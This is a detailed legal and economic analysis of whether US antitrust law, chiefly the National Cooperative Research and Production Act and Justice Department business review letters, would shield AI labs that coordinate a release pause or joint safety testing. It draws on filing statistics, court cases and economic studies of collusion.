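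Detrebling applies when a state attorney general sues for residents' losses, and it also caps damages under similar state antitrust laws. It does not apply to conduct that violates an existing antitrust order against the venture. If a court had already forbidden the labs to coordinate their releases, a filing would not protect them from treble damages for further coordination.

Plaintiffs can also still seek an injunction under the act. This could be the most serious gap for labs that sincerely want a pause, since within weeks a judge could order them to stop honoring the agreement, long before anyone calculated damages. The Justice Department and the FTC can still investigate and sue. Criminal prosecution remains possible in principle, although prosecutors could not use the per se rule against conduct the act covers.

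### Why testing fits and a promise to wait does not

Congress defined "joint venture" broadly to cover any group of activities for studying observable facts, developing or testing engineering techniques, experimentally testing "models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes," or exchanging and analyzing research information. Felstead thinks the definition would likely cover labs that jointly design and run red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, urged the antitrust agencies to build on the act when they write guidance about AI research, testing and safety standards. Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, generally favors cooperation among AI companies, but he would deny a safe harbor to naked agreements on output.

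Labs would need to be careful even with joint testing. According to the 1984 conference report, the act did not protect joint activity whose sole purpose was to prepare a product for the market, and a final check before release could look like that. In 1993 Congress added testing connected with production, but only for products that the venture itself makes, so the addition doesn't cover each lab's own model. Labs would be safer setting up the venture as research into dangerous capabilities, which fits the act's definition whether or not a release follows.

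The larger difficulty is that section 4301(b) lists eight exclusions. An activity on the list does not count as part of a joint venture, whatever the merits of the rest of the venture.

| Paragraph | Excluded activity | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Exchanging information on costs, sales, profits, prices, marketing or distribution | If the venture's purpose reasonably requires it |
| 2 | Restricting, requiring or otherwise involving members' marketing, distribution or provision of any product or service | Sharing the venture's own products among members; licensing or transferring intellectual property it developed (marketing it, under pre-1993 agreements) |
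| 3 | Restricting or requiring the sale or sharing of things developed outside the venture, or members' other research | If reasonably required to prevent misuse of proprietary information |
| 4 | Dividing a market with a competitor | None |
| 5 | Exchanging information on production outside the venture | If the venture's purpose reasonably requires it |
| 6 | Restricting, requiring or otherwise involving production outside the venture | None |
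| 7 | Using existing facilities for the venture's production | If it makes a new product or technology |
| 8 | Restricting or requiring members' other activities | If the venture's purpose reasonably requires it |

Paragraph 2 is an obstacle to protecting a release pause. The U.S. Congress wrote its key words in 1993, and they cover any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving the marketing, distribution, or provision" of a product or service by a member. Labs mostly sell access to models that run on the labs' own computers, which fits "provision" of a "service" well. If lab A promises labs B and C that it won't offer its new model until June, A has agreed to restrict its provision of a service.

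The paragraph also has no exception for necessity. Even if labs proved that a test needed six weeks and that an early release would ruin it, their agreement would still restrict provision. Paragraph 8 excuses reasonably necessary limits on members' activities, but it expressly leaves paragraphs 2, 3 and 6 unchanged.

Paragraph 3 would exclude a development pause, because it lets members restrict one another's outside research only as far as reasonably necessary to protect proprietary information. A venture might, for example, keep engineers who have seen a rival's unreleased model from working on a competing one, but it could not impose a general halt to training on the grounds that models were becoming dangerous. If a court regarded training a commercial model as production, paragraph 6 would exclude the halt as well.

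Felstead reads the exclusions in much the same way and has proposed that Congress amend them. A pause that falls under an exclusion is not automatically illegal, but it is subject to ordinary antitrust law, with treble damages and the risk of the per se rule.

### The best case for covering a pause

A lawyer for the labs could reply that Congress cannot have meant paragraph 2 literally. Nearly every joint test of a commercial product "otherwise involves" something a member sells, so a literal reading would exclude much of the research the act was supposed to encourage. Wright describes a narrower aim in the conference report, to keep cooperation on research from extending to the price and output of goods members sell outside the venture. On this view, a short hold that ends when the test ends is part of the research. The negotiators also objected only to ventures that *unreasonably* discourage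 commercial use, which suggests a reasonable delay might be acceptable.

This is a good argument against reading "otherwise involving" literally, but a much weaker one against reading "restricting" that way. A court could read "otherwise involving" narrowly and still conclude that a promise not to release a model restricts its provision. A hold also directly affects the output of a product that a member sells outside the venture, which the negotiators wanted to prevent. And Congress included an exception for reasonably necessary conduct in four of the eight paragraphs, so the lack of one in paragraph 2 looks deliberate.

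The House debate supports this reading. Representative Peter Rodino, a leading voice on the bill, said, "We are creating no exemptions for anticompetitive behavior." Wright cites him in arguing that the exclusions deny protection even to restraints that are ancillary to a legitimate research venture. Describing a hold during testing as an ancillary restraint might therefore help the labs in an ordinary antitrust case, but the act apparently still would not protect the hold.

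So the contrary reading probably fails for an explicit promise to wait. The labs would have a better chance if they agreed only to hand over each finished model for testing and left every release decision to the model's owner. This could still help safety, because in the trust version of the payoff example, a lab waits if it has good evidence that its rivals are waiting, and testers who have seen a rival's finished model can provide such evidence. The labs would have to be careful about what else they shared, since planned release dates count as marketing or distribution information, which paragraph 1 allows members to exchange only if the research reasonably requires it.

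Labs could also try to get around the exclusions by building a model together. The act lets partners agree on the venture's own production, so they could decide how slowly to build the joint model, and it lets them license the resulting intellectual property. To face only actual damages instead of triple damages, they would need to locate the venture's main facilities in the United States, and every company controlling a member would have to be American or come from a country that treats American firms as well as its own in such ventures. But none of this would allow the partners to hold back their separate models. To achieve a pause, they would have to put most of their frontier work into one venture, which would reduce competition far more than a few months' delay.

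A standards body looks more promising at first. For standards work, the act excludes only price restraints, market division and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, not limits on output. A body could write a standard that developers should not release a model until it passes certain tests, then certify the models that pass. Courts would judge this work under the rule of reason whether or not the body filed, and filing would limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages.

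These protections cover the standards body, not the companies that take part in it. The act leaves a participating company's liability unchanged if its business is likely to benefit directly from the standard. The body must also offer openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus, so a private group of four labs would not qualify. Felstead has suggested exploring whether an auditor shared by several labs could become a standards body. That might protect the auditor. Each lab could then decide for itself to follow the standard, but an agreement among the labs to follow it would fall under ordinary antitrust law.

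### How courts have applied the act

Courts have given labs very little guidance on what a filing protects. Dougherty (1999), in *Antitrust Advantages to Joint Ventures under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act*, searched for decisions applying the act or its 1984 predecessor and found none, and only a handful of opinions mentioned it.

The closest case was *Addamax Corp. v. Open Software Foundation, Inc.* (U.S. District Court, D. Massachusetts, 1995). Eight computer manufacturers had set up the foundation in 1988 to develop common operating-system software and registered it under the 1984 act. Addamax, which made security software, lost a bid to supply the foundation. It sued the foundation, Hewlett-Packard and Digital, alleging that the venture was a buyers' cartel that forced suppliers to accept low prices.

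The judge, Joseph Tauro, threw out the claims that relied on the per se rule. He used ordinary antitrust law to do so, without considering whether the act required it. He reasoned that joint buying often saves money and that the effects of standardization on the computer industry were too hard to gauge for automatic condemnation. Labs could make a similar argument about AI, but they would be defending a limit on output, which courts treat more harshly than joint purchasing.

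Registration did not stop Judge Tauro from examining the venture's motives. Hewlett-Packard had held a "Beat Sun" meeting about its competitor Sun, where officials discussed joining other manufacturers in a consortium. Tauro found enough evidence of a plan to hold back competitors that he would not rule out a conspiracy, and he wrote that companies cannot gain immunity by calling their agreement a joint venture. In 1998, an appeals court remarked that the foundation's registration had "no direct importance for the issues before us."

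Dougherty thought the lack of decisions perpetuated itself, because lawyers are reluctant to rely on a law that courts have not interpreted, and courts cannot interpret it until lawyers raise it. Labs that filed a notification for a release pause might have to ask for one of the first rulings on what paragraph 2 means, and in the subscription example $600 million would depend on that ruling.

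## Filing data since 1985: how many ventures notified and whether they colluded

Few joint research ventures seem to file under the NCRPA, even though a filing takes little more than a letter and can cut an antitrust award by two-thirds. The economist Albert Link counted 1,046 new ventures in the notices published from 1985 through 2012, fewer than 40 a year, with about 70 percent appearing before 1999. Economists have used the notices to study whether rivals who cooperate on research also stop competing on products, a question that matters just as much for a pause among AI labs.

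### How economists count the filings

Each filing leads to a notice in the Federal Register, so anyone can compile a list. Link started one in 1985 with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). He called it the Cooperative Research (CORE) database, and it counts each venture once, regardless of how many members the venture has (Link 2021, *Collaborative R&D and the National Research Joint Venture Database*).

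Counting ventures takes some judgment, partly because many notices only report membership changes in an existing venture. David Mowery's *Collaborative R&D* reports 575 new ventures for 1985 through 1994, most working on production processes rather than products. The CORE figures imply about 452 for the same ten years. A gap this large suggests that the two counts used different rules for what qualifies as a venture, so small year-to-year changes probably mean little.

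The larger problem is that nobody knows how many ventures could have filed but chose not to, so these counts can't show what share of eligible ventures filed. Dougherty thought it impossible to say how many ventures had used the act. A qualifying venture gets the rule of reason even if it doesn't file, so some lawyers may have advised clients to rely on that benefit without filing.

### The peak in 1995 and the decline afterwards

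The NSF published Link's counts for 1994 through 2003 in *Industrial technology alliances registered under National Cooperative Research and Production Act* (2006), part of its statistical series Science and Engineering Indicators. The averages below for earlier and later years come from subtracting those counts from Link's cumulative totals.

| Period | New ventures |
| --- | --- |
| 1985–1993 | about 43 a year |
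| 1994 | 63 |
| 1995 | 115 |
| 1996 | 97 |
| 1997 | 45 |
| 1998 | 31 |
| 1999 | 50 |
| 2000 | 45 |
| 2001 | 26 |
| 2002 | 30 |
| 2003 | 22 |
| 2004–2012 | about 15 a year |

The exact shape of the peak is uncertain because some ventures counted in 1996 may have filed in 1995. The Justice Department office that handles the notices closed temporarily between July and November 1995, and a government furlough followed in December and January. Between the two interruptions, the department published 24 notices of new ventures in one month, more than in any other month from 1985 through 1998. These delays cannot explain the later decline, since by 2003 the yearly count was less than a fifth of the 1995 count.

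Most of the 446 ventures from 1994 to 2003 that Link could assign to an industry were in manufacturing, including 101 in electrical equipment, 85 in transportation equipment, 56 in chemicals and 55 in computers and electronics. Petroleum and telecommunications had 43 each. Link's table has no separate row for software. Among all 913 ventures registered through 2003, 133 included a university and 111 a federal laboratory, so at least 70 percent had neither.

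Companies kept cooperating as filings fell. *Technology Linkages*, from the same NSF volume, reports that companies worldwide formed 695 new technology alliances in 2003, the highest number on record, while the Justice Department registered 22. The worldwide figure comes from newspapers and trade journals and includes foreign companies and simple research contracts, so the ratio between the two numbers is meaningless. But the two series moved in opposite directions, though the NSF warned that trends in the filings were only illustrative. American companies' spending on contract research also grew 9.4 percent a year after inflation from 1993 to 2003, about twice as fast as their spending on in-house research.

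Given these figures, the lack of a notice is very weak evidence that AI labs are not working together. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, which Felstead cites as an example of the cooperation he has in mind. A count of filings would not include that pilot unless one of the companies had notified the government.

### Why filings fell

Link, Paton and Siegel (2001), in *An Econometric Analysis of Trends in Research Joint Venture Activity*, tried to explain the decline statistically. They related the number of new ventures in each of the 166 months from March 1985 to December 1998 to the American trade balance in advanced technology, the share of corporate research money spent on development, industrial production, and the number of mergers.

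Only the trade balance predicted filings in every version of the model. American high-technology companies filed more ventures when they were doing badly against foreign competitors and fewer when they were doing well. Their share of the world market rose from 29.2 percent in 1994 to 37.5 percent in 1998, while filings fell sharply. If AI labs followed the same pattern, they would be most willing to cooperate when foreign developers were catching up, which is also when they would think they had the most to lose by pausing.

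Government funding also seems to have affected the number of filings. From 1990 the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program shared the cost of risky industrial research. Link and colleagues used a test that searches for the month when the relationships in a model change, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the date, and found a change in December 1991. Of the three possible causes they considered, only the program came early enough. The other two were Bill Clinton's election in November 1992 and the extension of the act to production in 1993. The program's budget later fell from $512 million in 1995 to $212 million in 1998, which fits the decline in filings.

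Picking the cause from a list of three is a loose method, since anything else that changed in 1991 would fit as well. The program and the filings might also have moved together because the program required ventures to file. *Sec. 295.24 Registration*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required any joint venture that won money from the program to notify the Justice Department and the FTC, and the program would not release the money until it had copies of the notification. The text dates from November 1998, at the end of the period Link and colleagues studied, but it refers to the act by its 1984 name, which suggests that the rule is older. If so, some of these ventures filed because the government required it, and their filings are poor evidence that companies valued protection from antitrust damages.

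Link and colleagues found no break in the filing pattern when Clinton was elected or when Congress extended the act to production. They had thought his election might push companies to seek protection, because Democratic administrations had tended to enforce antitrust law more strictly. Their test detects changes in the whole pattern, so it could miss a modest rise. Filings nearly doubled in 1995, but by 1997 they were below the 1994 level. So there is little sign here that greater fear of lawsuits or a broader safe harbor produces a lasting increase in filings. AI labs that have already been sued may fear lawsuits more than manufacturers did in 1992, though.

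Mergers are another possible explanation for the fall in filings. Companies that merge no longer need an agreement to share research, and mergers were very common in the late 1990s. In the basic model, more mergers were associated with fewer filings, but the association disappeared in some versions that accounted for the Advanced Technology Program.

Andrew Brod and Link gave a different explanation in *Trends in Cooperative Research Activity* (2001). They argued that companies look for partners when the economy is weak and they have less to spend on their own research, so the boom of the late 1990s kept filings down. *Technology Linkages* repeats this as an established finding, but the evidence looks weaker than that. Link and colleagues expected the same pattern, but in their basic model filings rose with industrial production, and once they accounted for the Advanced Technology Program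 they found no clear relationship either way. Later filings also give Brod and Link little support. Companies registered 26 ventures in 2001, when the United States had a recession, 30 in 2002 and 22 in 2003.

Link and colleagues concluded that the act was partly achieving its purpose, because companies under foreign pressure were using it. Their data support little more than that. The counts begin with the act, so they have no earlier baseline, and they do not measure how much money or effort went into each venture. They also cannot distinguish companies that joined a venture because of the act from those that would have joined anyway.

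### The argument that notification offered too little

In 1990, while filings were still rising, the law professor Thomas Jorde and the economist David Teece argued in *Innovation and Cooperation* that the 1984 act did not go far enough. Ventures that notified faced lower damages, but private parties could still sue them under a test whose outcome their lawyers could not predict. The act also covered only research. Jorde and Teece thought this reflected an outdated view that scientists invent something and then hand it to a factory. They argued that companies move back and forth between research, production and customers, so the law should also protect cooperation outside the laboratory.

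They proposed a safe harbor for collaborations whose members held less than about 20 to 25 percent of the market, and a procedure for the government to approve larger ones in advance. *Encouraging Production Joint Ventures* (1992) describes others, both academics and business leaders, who wanted Congress to go further and protect joint production and even joint distribution and marketing. Congress added production in 1993 but left out distribution and marketing, which is why the act's exclusions are such an obstacle to a release pause.

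The later filing data test only the part of this critique about scope. Congress broadened the range of activities a venture could protect, and filings did not stay high. But Congress did not adopt the stronger protection that Jorde and Teece wanted, so nobody knows how many companies would have asked for it. Their proposal is also poorly suited to a pause, because its market-share limit would probably exclude an agreement among the leading AI labs. Those labs would need to ask for approval, and an official would have to decide whether the delay was worth it.

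In an April 2026 comment to the antitrust agencies, Abbott still argued that companies unsure of the law would give up valuable projects, and that the losses are largest in new technologies because the missing products may never appear. He did not use filing data to show that firms were holding back. The decline in filings after 1995 would not prove his point, since the record of other alliances suggests that companies were cooperating anyway.

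### Recent filings and the AI bodies among them

Link's series ends in 2012, and nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. The individual notices are public, but counting them can overstate the number of new ventures, because a notice may only update an existing body's membership or activities. PolicyRisk's *MLCommons AI Group Expands with Global Companies and Experts* (2025), a web page about one such notice, links to six more from 2026, all of which are updates of this kind. The filers include The Open Group (information technology), the National Fire Protection Association (safety codes) and a council on blockchain security.

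Six notices are too few to describe a year of filings, but they suggest that a typical user of the act is now a standing organization with open membership and a lawyer who files an update every few months. Defense research consortia also use the act. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) for the Defense Industrial Based Consortium runs from page 8146 to page 8152 of that year's Federal Register.

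The clearest AI example is MLCommons, best known for benchmarks that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. It first filed on September 15, 2020. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2020) lists 46 members, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Nvidia, Alibaba, Baidu, several universities and one individual, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The venture's stated purpose was to do joint research on "the measurement and validation of machine learning" and publish the results.

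This filing resembles one that AI labs could make for joint safety testing. Competitors in chips and AI models, some of them Chinese, told the government that they would develop tests together and had to reveal little else. The notice also covers any other activities that the board of directors may approve from time to time. That phrase would be a poor basis for protecting a delay in releases, though labs might be tempted to copy it.

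MLCommons has kept its protection up to date by filing membership changes on December 2, 2024, and in February, May, August and October of 2025. Its latest update appears to be the one it filed on January 29, 2026, which the Department of Justice (2026) published that March. The new members include the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec, the Denver company Alignment Guard Laboratories, and several individuals. Link would have counted none of these six filings, made over fourteen months, as a new venture.

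The government is sometimes slow to publish these notices. The Justice Department took 13 days to publish the August 2025 update but 95 days to publish the one from December 2024. The biomedical consortium BIOMAP filed in July 2025, and its notice appeared on January 20, 2026. Filers keep their protection even if the notice is late, but anyone checking the Federal Register to see whether AI labs have filed might not learn of a filing for several months.

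The Frontier Model Forum is the body that most resembles a venture for a coordinated pause. Leading AI companies set up the nonprofit in 2023, and Felstead lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It identifies best practices, supports research and standards, and helps members share information about risks. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to exchange such information, though Felstead found very few public details about how the exchange works.

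A search by name finds no NCRPA notice from the Forum. Its members could have filed under another name, and much of the Forum's work may be low-risk enough that its lawyers see no need to file. Google, Microsoft and Meta almost certainly know about the act, since all three were original members of MLCommons. If they decided against filing for the Forum, they turned down inexpensive protection for work that fits the act much better than a pause does. That would be modest evidence that labs would not rush to file for a pause, although a pause would expose them to much larger claims and so give them a stronger reason to file.

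### Why joint research might lead to collusion

Some antitrust economists worry that a research venture can help its members collude outside it. People from rival companies meet regularly and learn about one another's plans. The venture may also sustain an understanding about prices that would otherwise fail, because a company that undercuts its partners risks losing their cooperation on research. Stephen Martin set out this second mechanism in *R&D Joint Ventures and Tacit Product Market Collusion* (1995).

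The same mechanism could sustain a pause. In the first payoff example, a lab earned 3 if both labs waited and 4 if it alone released. Suppose the two labs also run a testing venture worth 1.5 to each, and a lab that releases early is expelled. Waiting now earns 4.5 and releasing earns 4, so the threat of expulsion deters early release even if the labs never write down a penalty. An economist for the plaintiffs could describe this as a textbook case of research cooperation that supports a restraint on output.

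Legal cases reveal little about how often this happens. According to a note in the U.S. Code (2011), the 1993 amendments called for reports listing each newly notified venture and any antitrust case the Justice Department or the FTC brought against a notified venture. Even a complete list of cases would show only the collusion that officials detected and chose to challenge. Economists have therefore looked for indirect signs.

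### What happened when cartels became riskier

In August 1993 the Justice Department changed its leniency policy, which lets a cartel member escape prosecution by reporting the cartel. The first company to come forward before an investigation began would now receive immunity automatically, as would its employees who cooperated. The change made secret price fixing riskier, because every member had a reason to confess before the others did, but it did not make shared research less useful.

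Eric Helland and Michelle Sovinsky based a test on that difference in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* (2012). If companies join research ventures only for the research, tougher treatment of cartels should not affect how often they join. Helland and Sovinsky combined the NCRPA filings from 1986 to 2001 with companies' financial data and estimated how likely a given company was to join a given venture. They controlled for company and venture characteristics, and for the influence that research spending and venture membership have on each other.

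The probability of joining a venture fell by between 27 and 34 percent after the policy change in the three industries studied: telecommunications, petroleum refining, and computers and semiconductors. These are relative declines, and the initial probability may have been small. If a company had a 3 percent chance of joining a particular venture, a one-third drop would leave a 2 percent chance. Most of the joining also continued after the change, so the result is consistent with collusion being one attraction of some ventures and research being the main attraction of most.

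The raw count of new filings initially rose, peaking two years after the new leniency policy. The study could still be right, because Congress had extended the act to production two months before the policy, and federal research subsidies were still growing, both of which should have made ventures more attractive. But the subsidies shrank after 1995, and a statistical model that didn't fully account for this would attribute some of the later decline in filings to leniency.

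The method also has trouble ruling out the possibility that companies with nothing to hide avoided meeting their rivals because they thought prosecutors were more likely to ask about the meetings. Helland and Sovinsky's result is therefore good evidence that antitrust exposure affects who joins research ventures, but somewhat weaker evidence that the ventures that never formed would have fixed prices. Antitrust exposure would probably have some effect on which AI labs join ventures too, whatever their intentions.

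### What members' market shares reveal

In *Collusion through Joint R&D* (2014), Tomaso Duso, Lars-Hendrik Röller and Jo Seldeslachts studied product markets after companies joined notified ventures. They used market shares because prices are hard to compare across industries. They reasoned that members whose research cut costs would sell more and take customers from outsiders, while members who colluded would hold back output to raise the price and lose customers to outsiders.

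An invented market with three companies, two of which belong to a venture, illustrates the test. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 40 to make unless the venture lowers its members' cost. Each company chooses the output that maximizes its own profit given what the others produce, but when the members collude, they maximize their combined profit instead.

| | Members' output | Outsider's output | Price | Members' share |
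| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No venture | 30 | 15 | 55 | 67% |
| Members' cost falls to 32, no collusion | 38 | 11 | 51 | 78% |
| No cost saving, members collude | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50% |
| Members' cost falls to 32 and they collude | 25.3 | 17.3 | 57.3 | 59% |

The outsider's costs never change, so it produces more only when the price goes up. If the members' share falls, customers are therefore paying more than before. But the members can collude without losing share. If the venture cut their cost to 20 and they also colluded, the price would fall to about 53 and their share would rise to 71 percent. The test would miss this collusion because it detects only collusion whose effect outweighs the savings from research.

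Duso and his colleagues applied this to ventures notified under the act, correcting for the fact that companies choose whether to join and how much to spend on research. Ventures among companies that did not compete with one another seemed to make their members more efficient. But when direct competitors were linked by several ventures at once and these networks were large, members' market shares fell, which implies higher prices and worse-off customers.

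AI labs come close to that pattern. They sell similar products to the same customers, and some already meet through other bodies, as Google, Microsoft and Meta have done in both MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum. A new testing venture would add another tie. An economist could cite this study against the labs without assuming they have bad motives.

If four labs delayed their new models while a fifth kept releasing, the four would lose market share, and the test would classify the pause as collusion. That would be correct economically, since customers would have less to choose from. But the test cannot distinguish a delay for safety from a delay for profit, because it measures only what happens to buyers. If every lab joined the pause, no outsider would be left to gain customers, so the test would not detect collusion.

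### Experiments, and how much partners share

Companies that choose to form ventures may differ from other companies in ways no data set records. Laboratory experiments avoid that problem because the researcher decides who can cooperate. In *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?* (2008), Sigrid Suetens had pairs of participants play rival companies that repeatedly chose how much to spend on research and then what price to charge. When the participants could make binding agreements about research, but not about prices, their prices ended up closer to the level that two colluding companies would choose.

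This is the cleanest evidence that cooperation on one decision can spread to another. It is also the furthest from a real industry, since two people in a laboratory have no lawyers, shareholders or regulators to worry about. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found that pairs in a market experiment sometimes colluded, while groups of four or five hardly ever did. Unlike AI executives, their participants could not talk to one another. A pause may be less likely to spill over into pricing among four or five labs than between two, but the larger group may also be less likely to pause without an explicit agreement.

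Members of a venture can meet regularly without learning much about one another. Majewski, an economist at the Justice Department's Antitrust Division writing in a personal capacity, studied how notified consortia organize their work. Many seemed to arrange it so that members' know-how would not leak to the other members. Congress had hoped that the ventures would spread knowledge, but this secrecy makes collusion through shared secrets somewhat less likely. It is also a bad sign for a pause that relies on mutual inspection, because each lab would have to let other labs closely examine its most valuable unreleased model. Labs that guard their know-how as these companies did would probably insist on an outside tester.

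None of these studies observed an agreement to withhold a product. The field studies infer collusion from who joins a venture or who loses customers, and the experiment concerned prices. The economists could not have learned much more from the notices, which describe a venture's plans only in general terms. If the carmakers had filed their 1955 smog agreement under the modern act, Link would have counted it as a venture in transportation equipment. The notice might have mentioned joint research on pollution controls but omitted the clause that let each company veto the others' releases.

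## Business review letters: what the Justice Department has cleared, refused and later changed

A filing under the NCRPA probably can't protect a promise to delay a release, but labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter about that promise. These letters can address any proposed business conduct, including the limits on sales that Congress excluded from the NCRPA. The department's Antitrust Division has used them to clear exchanges of security information and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, some unusually close cooperation between competitors. None of the letters most similar to the AI case clears an agreement between rivals to withhold a finished product that customers want to buy.

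### What labs would have to submit

The business review procedure grew out of "railroad releases," in which the Antitrust Division agreed not to start criminal antitrust proceedings. The current rules are in section 50.6 of title 28 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure*. Anyone planning business conduct can ask in writing for the division's view. The division's letter covers only those who joined in the request, so if labs A, B and C ask about a pause and lab D joins the pause later, the letter does not cover D.

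The applicants must give the division all relevant data, complete copies of the operative documents, and a detailed account of any related oral understandings. The division can ask for more information, conduct its own investigation, or refuse to consider the request.

The division reviews only proposed conduct. In September 2026, three rival executives publicly agreed with Amodei's call to slow down, so the division might decide that an agreement already existed and that it was too late to request a review. It has made at least one exception. In 2020, because the president had declared a national emergency, it reviewed a plan that several drug companies had already begun to carry out.

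After its review, the division can state whether it intends to sue, can decline to answer, or can take any other position it thinks appropriate. Applicants can rely only on a signed letter, not on oral statements from officials. They can withdraw a request at any time, but the division may keep their documents and use them "for all governmental purposes," which presumably include investigating the applicants.

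The Antitrust Division publishes the request and its answer as soon as it answers, and the supporting documents within 30 days. Applicants can ask it to delay publishing particular documents for good cause, such as harm to their dealings with customers or competitors. An NCRPA filing, by contrast, stays mostly confidential. If labs asked for a letter about a pause, lawyers for their subscribers could read the labs' account of what each had agreed to do.

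### Why a letter binds neither courts, states nor customers

The Justice Department has no authority to give private parties advisory opinions, as the business review regulation states. A business review letter therefore states only what the Antitrust Division intends to do as of the letter's date. The division can still sue later if it concludes that the public interest requires it.

Courts decide for themselves what the Sherman Act prohibits, and states and customers can still sue, as they can whenever the federal government decides not to. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026) gives the same warning about courts and private litigants. A favorable letter also does not reduce damages, so labs that lost a suit by subscribers would still owe treble damages unless they also had an effective NCRPA notification that covered the conduct.

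A letter is most useful against criminal charges. According to the regulation, the division has never brought a criminal case after stating that it did not intend to sue, provided that the applicants had disclosed everything. This is past practice, not a promise. But an executive who could face up to ten years in prison might value a letter more than any protection in the NCRPA, which leaves criminal prosecution possible.

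The FTC offers advisory opinions under its own rules (16 C.F.R. §§ 1.1–1.4). The full commission answers if a question is substantial or novel and lacks clear precedent, or if the answer is of significant public interest. A coordinated AI pause would probably qualify on both grounds. When a commission opinion isn't practicable, FTC staff can give advice instead. Like the Justice Department, the FTC considers only proposed conduct and publishes its answers.

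Under the FTC's rules, if the commission withdraws an opinion, it will not take action against the applicants for what they did in good-faith reliance on it, as long as they disclosed all the relevant facts and stopped promptly when told. The Justice Department's rules include no such assurance. Labs with an FTC opinion could end a pause on the day the commission withdrew the opinion and face no FTC case over the earlier delay. The assurance does not cover staff advice, though, and it does not prevent the Justice Department, the states or subscribers from bringing their own cases.

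A well-known 2002 FTC staff opinion went further than most business review letters. The staff said it would not recommend a challenge to MedSouth, a group of competing Denver doctors who wanted to negotiate fees jointly with insurers. The doctors planned to coordinate patient care through shared records and treatment guidelines, and the joint fees were part of selling that combined service. Insurers could still contract with each doctor separately. Customers would have no similar alternative in a release pause, because no participating lab would sell them its new model.

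### How many companies ask and how long they wait

Companies rarely use the procedure. The table below combines figures from the FY 1999–2008 and FY 2010–2019 editions of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics*. The last row uses the FY 2015–2024 edition.

| Fiscal years | Requests | Granted | Denied | Declined to answer | Withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
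| 1999–2008 | 81 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| 2010–2019 | 33 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 2020–2024 | 11 | 9 | 1 | not listed | 4 |

The outcomes don't add up to the number of requests because some requests carried over from one period to the next. For 2009, which falls between the first two rows, the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics, FY 2005–2014* lists three requests and five letters granted.

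Companies requested 13 to 15 business reviews a year around 2000 but only about three a year in the 2010s. Few ventures use the NCRPA, but from fiscal year 2015 through 2024 the division received 152 initial filings under it for joint research and development, compared with 25 requests for business reviews. Companies evidently prefer notifying the government to requesting a review, which is understandable because a request requires them to disclose much more.

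The workload tables do not include waiting times. Morrison Foerster put the usual wait at three to six months, but the size of the backlog suggests that it was often longer. Dividing the number of pending requests by the number closed each year gives a rough estimate of the average wait. From 2010 through 2019, the division had an average of 3.7 requests pending at the end of the year and closed 3.4 a year, which implies a wait of about 13 months. The same calculation for 1999 through 2008 gives about 21 months.

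Both estimates probably include requests that had stalled because the applicants were slow to supply documents or had lost interest. In 2003 the division closed 26 requests, by far the most in any year, and half were withdrawals. A well-prepared applicant might therefore get an answer within the three to six months. But even three months is longer than some pauses would last, so labs would have to seek approval for a standing plan before they knew which model would trigger it. They would also have to describe the plan in enough detail for the division to judge it.

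The division moved much faster in the pandemic. In March 2020, it and the FTC said they would aim to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all necessary information. The pork producers' trade association submitted its request on May 8 and received an answer on May 15. In July, six drug companies received an answer in eight days. The Department of Justice's *Business Reviews* page also lists an expedited procedure for hurricanes, so the division could presumably create one for AI if officials considered the danger urgent.

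The division issued the pandemic letters faster, but they gave less protection. They lasted only one year, and the division warned that its review had been less thorough than usual and applied only to conduct arising from the pandemic.

The division then granted no requests in fiscal years 2022 through 2024. It restarted the program on July 8, 2026, when Dina Kallay, a deputy assistant attorney general, gave companies an "open invitation" to submit requests in a speech, according to Morrison Foerster. The firm cautioned that staff shortages could make the wait longer than before. The speech's prepared text, *The Innovation Dance*, is about patents and does not mention the program, so it contains no target for response times.

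### Sharing information about threats

The best precedents for AI safety cooperation are about cybersecurity. In 2000 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry, proposed a program in which energy companies would exchange information about computer attacks. A presidential commission had concluded in 1997 that sharing such information was the quickest way to protect essential industries.

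EPRI's members wanted to compare methods for assessing vulnerabilities, stress-testing their systems and recovering from attacks. They also planned to share information about weaknesses they had found in particular products, including security test results and doubts about supposed fixes. The products' manufacturers would get this information and could join the discussion. EPRI thought the exchange might lead to common security specifications for future equipment, and that members might later report attacks to one another in real time.

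The U.S. Department of Justice said it was not inclined to challenge any of this, and thought the exchange could even help competition if it cut the cost of security and the savings reached consumers. But it relied on several assurances from EPRI:

- Members would exchange only information related to physical security and cybersecurity.
- They would not discuss equipment prices or reveal any company's prices, capacity or future plans.
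- Neither EPRI nor its members would recommend for or against a vendor's products.
- Each member would decide for itself what to buy and how much security risk to accept.
- Any company directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on equal terms.

AI labs could share jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), test methods and fixes on much the same terms. The ban on discussing future plans would be harder to accept, since coordinating a delay usually requires knowing when rivals intend to release their models. The division also counted EPRI's ban on discussing "future product innovation" among its reasons for clearing the program. Sharing test results on an unreleased model could easily conflict with that ban by revealing what the model's maker had achieved and how soon it could sell the model.

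Another difference is that the energy companies were mostly exchanging information about equipment they had bought from others, whereas labs would be testing the products they compete on. A lab that learns a rival's model is far behind its own might decide it can slow down without losing its lead, even if no one has asked it to.

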